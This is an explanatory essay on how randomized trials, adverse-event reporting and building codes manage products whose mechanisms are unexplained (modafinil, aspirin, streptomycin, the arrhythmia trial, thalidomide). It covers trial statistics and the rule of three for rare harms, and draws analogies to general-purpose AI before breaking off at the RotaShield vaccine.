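# Clinical trials, adverse-event reporting and building codes as substitutes for theory, and what they offer general-purpose AI

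## Drugs and structures used without a full explanation

People relied on many drugs and structures long before anyone could fully explain why they worked or when they would fail. Masons built stone vaults centuries before there was a science of forces, and doctors still prescribe medicines whose action in the body nobody has fully traced. Three institutions developed to limit the resulting harm: randomized trials, which compare treatments in groups formed by chance; the reporting of harms after a product goes on sale; and written design rules, such as building codes. General-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not foresee, raises a similar problem because its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour either. Whether these institutions can help with AI depends on what each one does and what kind of explanation is missing.

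The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, in 1998. Doctors prescribe it to adults who are excessively sleepy because of narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work. Cephalon states in the drug's official label, *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), that the mechanism by which it promotes wakefulness "is unknown". The company had to include this statement because the Code of Federal Regulations, in *21 CFR § 201.57* (1997), already required manufacturers to disclose when they did not know how a drug acted.

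The evidence that modafinil helps people with narcolepsy came from two nine-week trials. Investigators randomly assigned 558 patients to one of two doses or a placebo. They measured how long the patients could stay awake under test conditions and how much their overall condition changed. Neither measurement requires knowing what the drug does in the brain.

Cephalon lists what researchers have found about how modafinil works. The drug binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the spaces between nerve cells, and it does not keep mice awake if they lack that protein. These findings suggest that modafinil works through dopamine. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats and leaves modafinil's effect intact, so the evidence does not yet give a consistent explanation.

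Aspirin was on sale for decades before researchers explained how it works, and how many decades depends on what counts as an explanation. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made the first pure sample in August 1897, and the company began selling it in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of aspirin's family of painkillers. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin inhibits the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that help set off inflammation (the Nobel Prize page *John R. Vane* gives the year). The Nobel Assembly credited this discovery with clarifying how aspirin acts (*Press release*, 1982). Philip Majerus and his collaborators worked out the reaction at the molecular level in the mid-1970s, according to the review *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*.

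The later date, 1995, refers to work by a team under Michael Garavito at the University of Chicago, which used X-rays to find where the reaction happens. Aspirin leaves a piece of itself inside a tunnel in the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, and the piece blocks the raw material from entering. *How aspirin works* (University of Chicago Chronicle, 1995) overstated the finding by presenting it as the end of a mystery nearly a century old. Scientists already knew which enzyme aspirin acts on, as the University of Chicago Magazine (1995) acknowledged two months later. For the explanation most people have in mind, 1971 is the better date.

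### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, named this kind of borrowing "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual debt* (2022), he defines it as what people take on when they find that something works and use it without knowing why. They may find the explanation soon, after a century, or never. Zittrain took his date for aspirin from the Chicago newspaper, so aspirin went unexplained for about seventy years rather than a hundred, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. He doesn't oppose such borrowing, and remarks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

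He has three worries about letting the debt grow, and machine learning raises all of them. One is that people who do not know how something works cannot easily predict how it will handle unusual situations. Students at MIT imperceptibly altered the pixels of a photograph of a cat, and Google's image classifier then labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle. A system with some theory of whiskers and ears could still make mistakes, but people could anticipate what kind.

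Drugs can also interact badly with one another. With *n* drugs on the market there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the count rises far faster once patients take three or four at a time. Nobody tests every combination, so many bad interactions are discovered only after the drugs go on sale. Zittrain expects the same of AI systems that use one another's output, and gives the example of two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, while the rival's software set its own at 127.059% of the first. Each round of adjustment multiplied both prices by about 1.27, until a textbook on flies cost more than $1.7 million. The example is a little awkward for him because the sellers understood their own one-line pricing formulas perfectly well, though nobody had an account of how the two worked together.

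His third worry is that companies, which hold much of the data, may be content with answers that work, and that if public funding follows them, fewer researchers will go back to find the theory. This is a prediction about institutions, and it is harder to check than the other two.

### Four gaps in an explanation

"Nobody knows how it works" can describe at least four different situations:

- Nobody knows what the product acts on. For a drug, this means that it has no known molecular target, the protein or other molecule to which it binds to produce its effect.
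- Researchers know the target but cannot trace the steps from there to the benefit.
- They understand the parts but have no theory of how the assembled whole behaves.
- Nobody can predict when the product will fail.

The figures people quote about unexplained drugs mostly concern missing targets, and they are less alarming than they look. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) started from two earlier reviews. One reported that 7% of approved drugs lacked a defined molecular target, and the other could not assign a target that explained the drug's action for about 18%.

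The team found that 127 of the 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database, had no recorded primary target. They set aside some very large molecules and products to which the question hardly applied, such as diagnostic agents and drugs that do not act on a protein. That left 78 drugs, or 5.6%. A computer program then compared each drug's chemical structure with those of compounds known to bind to more than 2,500 targets, because similar molecules tend to bind to similar targets, and the team searched the literature for confirmation. For most of the drugs, the literature already contained a plausible target that DrugBank had not recorded. After this search and an update to DrugBank, 13 drugs remained, fewer than 1%. On a second list, of 1,431 drugs approved worldwide, the number without a known target fell from 352 to 44.

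So the 7% largely reflected poor record-keeping, though the team could not assign a target to some drugs, including metformin, one of the most widely prescribed in the world. Researchers also still find drugs by their effects and look for the cause afterwards. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined 50 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 and that were the first to work in their particular way. Researchers had found 28 by looking for a useful change in cells or animals, and 17 by choosing a target first.

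Knowing a drug's target is not enough to explain how the drug works. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues write that "demonstrating a target does not demonstrate a mechanism of action". Their laboratory tests could show that a drug binds to a protein in a dish, but showing that this binding is what helps the patient would take experiments in whole animals, and even those can miss something. Many drugs also act on several proteins at once, so the identified one may not be the one that matters most. Accepted targets can also be wrong. Pharmacologists had long believed that benzquinamide, a drug against nausea, acts on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but the team found no direct evidence for this in the literature and almost no effect on those receptors when they tested it. The drug bound to adrenergic and dopamine receptors instead.

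Drug databases can obscure the difference between identifying a drug's target and explaining how the drug works. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* explains that ChEMBL, a large drug database, records a mechanism of action as a link between a drug and its therapeutic target. By that convention, modafinil's mechanism is nearly known, because researchers have found a protein that the drug binds to and apparently needs in order to work. Its manufacturer still calls the mechanism unknown, and both descriptions are defensible.

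Aspirin's target had been known for decades when trials linked daily use to less spread of cancer, with a rate about 36% lower in pooled results, but the steps connecting the target to this effect were still unexplained. Yang, Yamashita-Kanemaru and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Aspirin prevents metastasis by limiting platelet TXA2 suppression of T cell immunity*. Blood platelets make a substance called thromboxane A2, which holds back the immune cells that attack stray cancer cells, and aspirin stops the platelets from making it. The experiments were in mice, so it remains to be shown whether aspirin works this way in patients.

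The table places four very different things against the four gaps.

| | Do we know what it acts on or is made of? | Do we know how that produces the benefit? | Is there a theory of the whole? | Can anyone predict failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | Partly | No | No | Only as a rate in groups of patients |
| Medieval vault, as its builders knew it | Yes, from experience | Partly | No | Not beyond the range of earlier designs |
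| Modern steel frame | Yes | Yes | Yes, under stated assumptions | Largely, with a margin for error |
| Large neural network | Yes, down to every number | For some components | No | No |

Medieval masons used proportions that had worked in earlier buildings and had no theory to derive them from. When a patron wanted something taller, they found out whether it would stand by building it. The choir vaults of Beauvais cathedral fell in 1284, about twelve years after they were completed. An engineer designing a steel frame today can calculate the force in each beam and column, and knows the strength of steel well from laboratory tests, but is still unsure what loads the frame will carry and how good the work on site will be.

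A pharmacologist may not know which molecule a drug touches, whereas the developers of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose AI, can read every number in it and repeat every step of arithmetic that led to an answer. They still have no theory that predicts from those billions of numbers how the network will behave on a question nobody has asked before. Zittrain made the same observation about Google's image classifier, whose builders knew how they had built it but not how it recognized a given cat. Knowledge of failures matters most for safety, and we have less of it for a network than for modafinil, whose failures at least occur at rates that someone can measure in a reasonably stable population.

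### What "acceptably safe" means

All three institutions allow some harm. A product is acceptably safe when its harm stays at a level that society tolerates for the sake of the benefit. Aspirin, for example, still does harm even though its mechanism is very well understood. It blocks prostaglandins, which protect the stomach from its own acid. The Nobel Assembly pointed out in 1982 that a drug that does this can cause ulcers, and pharmacies continued to sell aspirin.

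The FDA applies much the same standard to therapies made from living cells. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 27 that the agency had approved by February 2024. The official documents for several of them, including one for prostate cancer and one for melanoma, describe the mechanism as unknown. Manufacturers must have a laboratory test of each product's potency, but the results need not correspond to how well patients do. A product may still go on sale if it works in patients and its balance of risk and benefit is acceptable.

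That balance depends on the use. People with advanced melanoma may reasonably accept dangers that nobody would accept from a headache pill. The public tolerates far less risk from buildings, partly because the people inside have seldom chosen it, though it still tolerates some. A designer who aimed for zero risk would never finish, because each extra tonne of steel only makes collapse a little less likely.

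### The three institutions

A randomized trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in treatment. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause, even if no one knows how it works. The method gained its force from approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the results of required tests.

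The patients who take a drug after its trials are more numerous and more varied than those who took part, so pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, continues after the drug goes on sale. Much of the evidence comes from spontaneous reports, in which a clinician, patient or company describes a harm and names the suspected product. Enough similar reports may amount to a safety signal, meaning evidence strong enough to justify an investigation, and the regulator can then change the label or withdraw the drug. People can file a report without knowing how the drug might have caused the harm, although a plausible mechanism makes the suspicion easier to believe.

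Clinical trials and adverse-event reporting do not suit bridges, because engineers usually build each bridge once and cannot test it on volunteers. A building code sets rules that a designer can follow and an inspector can check before anyone uses the structure. One of its main tools is the factor of safety, the required ratio of a structure's calculated strength to its expected load. This margin allows for weak material, careless work and unforeseen loads. Engineers still need some theory to calculate the strength.

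## What a randomized trial shows without knowing the mechanism

A randomized trial needs almost no theory. Investigators need to know which treatment each patient was randomly assigned and what happened to that patient afterwards, and it takes only a short argument to infer a cause from those two facts.

### Why chance assignment is enough

Each patient *i* in a trial has two potential outcomes, *Y*ᵢ(1) with the drug and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), which nobody can observe because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Investigators can still estimate the average effect, which is the mean of *Y*(1) across all patients minus the mean of *Y*(0).

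Simply comparing people who take a drug with people who don't will usually mislead. The gap between their average outcomes has two parts:

observed gap = average effect on those who took the drug + the gap there would have been if nobody had taken it

If doctors save a drug for their sickest patients, the last term makes the drug look worse than it is. Chance assignment makes that term zero on average. A coin toss has no connection with a patient's age, genes or severity of illness, or with anything that nobody has thought to measure. The treated patients are therefore a random sample of everyone in the trial, and so are the untreated ones. The difference between the two group means then estimates the average effect, and the investigators never had to ask how the drug works. They do have to assume that one patient's treatment leaves the other patients' outcomes alone. (This can fail with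 vaccines, which also protect the neighbours.)

A made-up trial with four patients shows what chance assignment does and doesn't guarantee.

| Patient | Days ill without the drug | Days ill with the drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The true average effect is −1.5 days. There are six ways to choose two of the four patients for treatment, and they give differences between the group means of −5, −2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and +2 days. These average exactly −1.5. But if A and B, the two sickest, get the drug, the difference is +2 days and a useful drug looks harmful. The groups in any particular trial may therefore not match, but randomization leaves chance as the only source of mismatch, and statisticians can calculate how much mismatch chance is likely to produce. The usual measure is the standard error of the difference,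 roughly √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀), where *s* is the spread of outcomes in each group and *n* is its size. Quadrupling the number of patients in each group halves the standard error.

Ronald Fisher developed the theory behind randomization in the 1920s at an agricultural research station. He wrote that randomization relieves the experimenter of worry about "the innumerable causes by which his data may be disturbed". Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who did most to bring the method into British medicine, had a more practical reason for using it, according to Matthews (2026), a history of the idea. Doctors running trials had usually given the new treatment to every second patient, so they knew what the next patient would get. In a trial of a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s, they had put older patients in the control groups to avoid wasting serum on them. Hill wanted the order of treatments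 to be unpredictable and concealed.

Matthews thinks Hill undervalued Fisher's argument. Even if no doctor cheats, alternation gives valid statistics only if patients arrive in random order, and nobody has arranged that. Hill kept defending alternation in his textbook until the 1955 edition, seven years after his most famous trial.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If doctors know who is getting the drug, they may care for those patients differently or read their X-rays more favorably. Blinding prevents this by hiding the assignment from patients, doctors, or at least whoever judges the results. Investigators also name the deciding outcome in advance. If they instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes and chose among them afterwards, a useless drug would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing the usual 5% significance test on at least one. Finally, they count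 patients in their assigned group even if they stop treatment, because the people who stop are rarely a random selection.

### Streptomycin

In 1946 Britain could afford only a little streptomycin, a new American antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria in the test tube and looked promising in guinea pigs. The Medical Research Council first used it against two forms of the disease that were almost always fatal, so any recovery was convincing without a control group. The drug's effect on tuberculosis of the lungs was harder to judge because many patients recovered without it. Hill argued that, because the drug was so scarce, it would be unethical not to compare it with bed rest, the standard treatment.

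John Crofton, who coordinated the trial at one of the hospitals, described the procedure in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had severe, recent disease in both lungs. Once the coordinating centre had accepted a patient, staff opened the next numbered envelope in the series for that patient's hospital and sex. The card inside read S for streptomycin or C for control, and random numbers determined the order of the cards. Control patients got no placebo, so the doctors treating them knew which patients were getting streptomycin, but the three specialists who graded the monthly X-rays did not. The patients did not know they were in a trial, which no ethics committee would allow today.

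After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths in the control group, but that appears to be a mistake. In *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (2009), the statistician Peter Armitage put the ratio of the two death rates at 3.70 and the chi-square statistic, a measure of how far the groups differ, at 7.38. Both figures match 14 deaths, not 15. If streptomycin had made no difference to anyone, random assignment would have produced a gap this large less than once in a hundred trials. The size of the benefit was much less certain. The gap was 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about 6 to 34.

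Nobody could then have explained how streptomycin kills the bacterium. It interferes with the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, and biologists had yet to describe ribosomes properly. The trial could still measure the drug's benefit. By the end of a year, 12 streptomycin patients had died, against 24 in the control group. But many streptomycin patients improved and then got worse, and the comparison between the groups didn't explain why. Bacteriologists working in the laboratory during the trial connected the decline to bacteria that had become resistant to the drug. In later trials, adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, worked much better and made resistance less common.

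### A plausible mechanism and more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested encainide and flecainide, drugs that doctors already prescribed widely. After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can also set off fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Both drugs suppress extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths.

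Investigators at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with sudden cardiac death as the main outcome, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. All of them first took one of three drugs (moricizine was the third) to test whether it controlled the extra beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 2,309 patients at this stage. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats were controlled were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. This design favoured the theory, because its first step, controlling the extra beats, had already succeeded in everyone being compared.

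In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the final counts, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
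| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with a few such patients could hardly have noticed the increase, because the drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended and some people die after a heart attack on any treatment. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the danger either. The investigators stopped giving the drugs in 1989 without knowing why they caused more deaths, and in 1991 they wrote that the mechanisms "remain unknown".

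Another drug, d-sotalol, also failed, though it acts on a different channel in heart cells. When investigators later gave it to similar patients, 5.0% died, compared with 3.1% on placebo, according to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*. Doctors have also made the opposite mistake. They long believed that beta blockers, which slow the heart, would be dangerous after a heart attack, until trials showed that patients who took them did better, as LaBaer (2025) recounts in *The Ongoing Biomedical Revolution Created by Rethinking How to Learn*.

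Jeremy Howick uses the arrhythmia trial to argue that trial evidence should outrank reasoning from mechanisms, at least when these are complicated and poorly understood. Bennett Holman replies that experts had never agreed on the mechanism. In his account, as summarized in Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021), Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide what the companies would have to prove. Its industry-backed chairman steered it towards accepting a reduction in extra beats as sufficient evidence, and the companies' marketing helped the theory gain acceptance.

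Holman's history weakens the claim that good mechanistic reasoning failed here, because much of the reasoning was not very good. But it also exposes a weakness in trials, which measure only the outcome that investigators choose to count. Earlier trials of encainide and flecainide had correctly shown that the drugs suppress extra beats. Investigators still need some theory to know whether a convenient outcome, such as a heartbeat on a recording, can stand in for the one patients care about.

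People also have to see the result. In 1980 investigators tested lorcainide, a related drug, in patients with suspected heart attacks. Nine of the 49 patients who received it died, compared with one on placebo, and the investigators attributed the difference to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the trial was not published until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

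### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug works. Under the previous law, of 1938, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after a fixed period unless the FDA objected.

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, the application to sell it went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, in September 1960. She repeatedly refused to clear it because she found the safety data inadequate, and later because of reports that it damaged nerves. She was still refusing when German doctors connected the drug with the birth defects in late 1961. The American applicant had meanwhile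 legally given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as "investigational" supplies.

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years on a drug bill that was mostly about prices and was close to failing. The thalidomide scandal revived it, and in October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which the law defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Investigators also had to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

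The rule requiring drugs to be effective was rather poorly matched to the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and even a perfect trial of its effect on sleep would have missed the harm to limbs unless it had included women in early pregnancy and followed them to birth. Other measures addressed that harm more directly, including the reporting systems that several governments set up in the following years. The effectiveness rule still made a large difference. The FDA applied it to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

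The law did not require drug makers to explain how a drug worked. When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use during pregnancy, nobody knew which protein it acted on. Researchers in Japan identified the protein in 2010.

Companies now usually collect the evidence in phases:

- In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug for the first time. Investigators start with low doses and watch for side effects and for how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
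- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, so that investigators can choose a dose and look for early signs of benefit.
- Phase 3 usually means randomized trials in several hundred to several thousand patients. These supply most of the evidence for approval, and they are too small to reveal most rare harms.
- Phase 4 covers studies after approval.

The FDA traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. Trials after approval, known as phase 4, are much less orderly. In *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019), Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues followed 37 products that the FDA had approved between 2009 and 2012 without asking for new clinical studies. They found 600 later company trials, with a median of 44 participants. Most of the trials tested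 the product on other diseases, and only 12% were solely about the use that the FDA had first approved. Companies have much more reason to look for new markets than to retest a product for a use that is already approved.

### Will it work here?

A doctor reading about a drug trial wants to know what the drug will do for patients who weren't in it. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argued in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that a trial alone cannot answer this. Even a perfect trial establishes only that the treatment worked, on average, for its participants.

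Their argument depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that must be in place before a treatment can work. In one of her examples, Tennessee assigned pupils at random to small or ordinary classes in the 1980s, and those in the small classes learned more. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but the gains were hard to find. It had too few qualified teachers and too little classroom space for all the new classes, whereas Tennessee had run its experiment only in schools that had room. The Tennessee trial was sound, but it had not tested whether smaller classes would help where qualified teachers and space were scarce.

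A trial's result can also fail to carry over when the treatment is the same but the patients differ. Suppose a drug saves 10 lives per 100 patients of one kind and causes 5 deaths per 100 patients of another. In a trial where 80% of the patients are of the first kind, the drug will save a net 7 lives per 100. If a hospital where only 20% are of that kind gives the drug to all its patients, it will lose a net 2 lives per 100.

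To get from "it worked in the trial" to "it will work here", someone has to accept four premises:

1. The trial's estimate is correct for the people who took part.
2. The new patients will get the same treatment, at the same dose and with similar care.
3. Patients who are alike in whatever changes the drug's effect will respond alike in both places.
4. Either the mix of such patients is the same in both places, or someone knows what those characteristics are, how common they are here, and how patients with each of them did in the trial.

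Randomization supports only the first. The others depend on knowledge about patients, hospitals and, to some extent, how the drug works.

Statisticians have a partial solution to this problem. Senn (2004) describes the hope that a treatment's effect is nearly constant on some scale. If a drug reduces everyone's risk of death by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk to 15% and a 2% risk to 1.5%. The same proportional reduction then applies to new patients, although the number of lives saved depends on their initial risk. But a constant proportion is itself an assumption about how the drug acts, and it has to be checked in different kinds of patients.

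A finding of harm may also not apply to patients unlike those in the trial. The *Preliminary report* of the arrhythmia trial stated that nobody knew whether its results applied to other patients. Doctors nevertheless began avoiding flecainide in almost anyone with an abnormal heart. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that this went too far. Nearly 80% of the trial's patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had a normally pumping heart.

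One reply from defenders of trials is to run the trial where the treatment will be used. A pragmatic trial takes ordinary patients in ordinary hospitals, with few exclusions. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial compared dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care in 6,425 people in hospital with Covid-19. After 28 days 22.9% of those given the steroid had died, against 25.7% of the others. Applying this result to another British hospital requires far fewer assumptions. But the effect varied with how much help patients needed with breathing. Among patients on ventilators, deaths fell from 41.4% to 29.3%, while among those who needed no oxygen there was no benefit and possibly some harm. A hospital that treated mostly mild cases and applied the average would have made the mistake that Deaton and Cartwright describe. It could avoid the mistake because the investigators had analyzed these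 groups separately.

Replication tests the premises more directly. If a drug works in several trials with different patients and doctors, the differences between the trials probably don't matter much. Expecting the drug to work in a new place is still an inference from the places where it has been tried, but people reason this way about most things. This kind of inference has been more reliable for drugs than for school reforms, probably because bodies vary less from place to place than school systems do.

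Mechanistic evidence can suggest which differences are likely to matter. Karakasis and colleagues point out that flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart, which can make the signal circle back in muscle short of blood and start a dangerous rhythm. If so, the danger should be greatest soon after a heart attack and smaller in patients with a good blood supply. Data from patients treated outside trials fit this fairly well. In one large group, flecainide and similar drugs were associated with worse outcomes than sotalol in patients with blocked coronary arteries, but with no increase in deaths in selected patients whose arteries were only narrowed.

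This explanation is about as plausible as the one that first led doctors to prescribe the drug. Karakasis and colleagues accept that the explanation is not enough to change practice, and ask for prospective studies in the patients they think could take flecainide safely.

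## How many patients it takes to detect a rare harm

The arrhythmia trial detected a harm that killed about one extra patient in 21. Many serious harms are hundreds of times rarer, and a trial of ordinary size may not include any cases. Investigators who see no cases can still work out how common the harm could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability at 5%:

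(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 1,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3 in 1,000. The true risk may be far lower, or zero. The approximation is close even for small groups. For 20 patients it gives 3/20, or 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

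In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, but such results did not show that the risk was zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) examined published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

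By the same rule, investigators need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

### How many people take a drug before approval

Few drugs come near that number. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to their medians. The first two rows also include the cancer medicines and vaccines.

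| Type of medicine | Median number of people exposed | Upper bound on a harm nobody has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medicines (322) | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Rare-disease medicines (176) | 333 | 1 in 110 |
| Cancer medicines (149) | 588 | 1 in 200 |
| Vaccines (29) | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |

These bounds are somewhat optimistic, because the counts include healthy volunteers and people who took only a single dose. The EU approved Picato, a gel for sun-damaged skin, in 2012, after 1,165 people had used it for at most three days each. The gel left the market in 2020 because users had a higher rate of skin cancer. A larger trial would not have helped much unless investigators had also followed patients for longer.

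The median number of people studied before approval, across all new medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, 2013) made the same count for 2000 to 2010 and found medians of 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for rare-disease ones. The median for ordinary medicines has hardly changed since, but the share of rare-disease medicines has grown from 20% to 35%. Bouwman and colleagues also point to faster approval routes and drugs aimed at narrower groups of patients.

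Both teams compared their counts with *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline for drugs that people take for long periods against diseases that are not life-threatening. It was issued by ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Both teams put its minimum at 1,000 people in all, with 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year, but it calls for about 1,500 in all and 300 to 600 for six months. They also complained that it gives no reasons for its thresholds, which is only partly true. *Population Exposure* considers 300 to 600 people treated for six months enough to observe delayed harms that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. It bases the 100 on the rule of three: if nobody in a group that size has a serious reaction within a year, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3%. It gives no such calculation for the total of 1,500.

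Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of ordinary long-term medicines falling short of the six-month standard rose from about 20% to 46%, mostly because of missing data. The EU's public reports lacked a usable six-month figure for 57 of the 154 medicines, compared with 6 of 84 in the earlier study. Among medicines with a usable figure, about 86% met the standard, compared with 88% before.

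Even a company that meets the ICH guideline will know little about rare harms. ICH states that it does not expect testing before approval to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. FDA likewise accepts in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that some risks will become apparent only once tens of thousands or millions of people use a product.

### When the harm also happens without the drug

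So far the calculation has assumed that only the drug could cause the harm. But people have heart attacks, strokes and liver failure without taking any new drug, so a single case in a trial proves very little. Investigators have to compare the number of cases with the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs in people who did not take the drug.

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people who don't take a drug and 2 in 10,000 who do. Among 30,000 people who take the drug, investigators should expect six cases instead of three. But even if the drug were harmless, they would see six or more cases by chance about 8% of the time. If it did double the risk, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

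A randomized trial needs enough patients to tell the two rates apart. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the risk without the drug and *p*₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.0002, the trial needs about 235,000 people in each group, or 470,000 in total.

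The number is so large because even a huge trial would contain few cases, on average about 24 in the control group and 47 in the drug group. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about √(24 + 47), or 8.4. The expected difference of about 23.5 is 2.8 times that, which is the multiple the formula requires (1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8).

Larger effects take far fewer patients to detect. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that for a harm with a background rate of 1 in 5,000, detecting a doubling takes 117,697 people in each group, while detecting a tenfold increase takes only 5,323. Drugs that slightly increase a fairly common harm can also escape notice. In a combined analysis of trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, about 36 in 10,000 control patients had heart attacks, and the drug appeared to raise the odds by 43%. A single trial would have needed about 60,000 patients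 to confirm that increase.

### RotaShield and its successors

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into the next. The condition can be fatal if untreated. About 1 infant in 2,000 to 3,000 develops it in the first year of life even without the vaccine.

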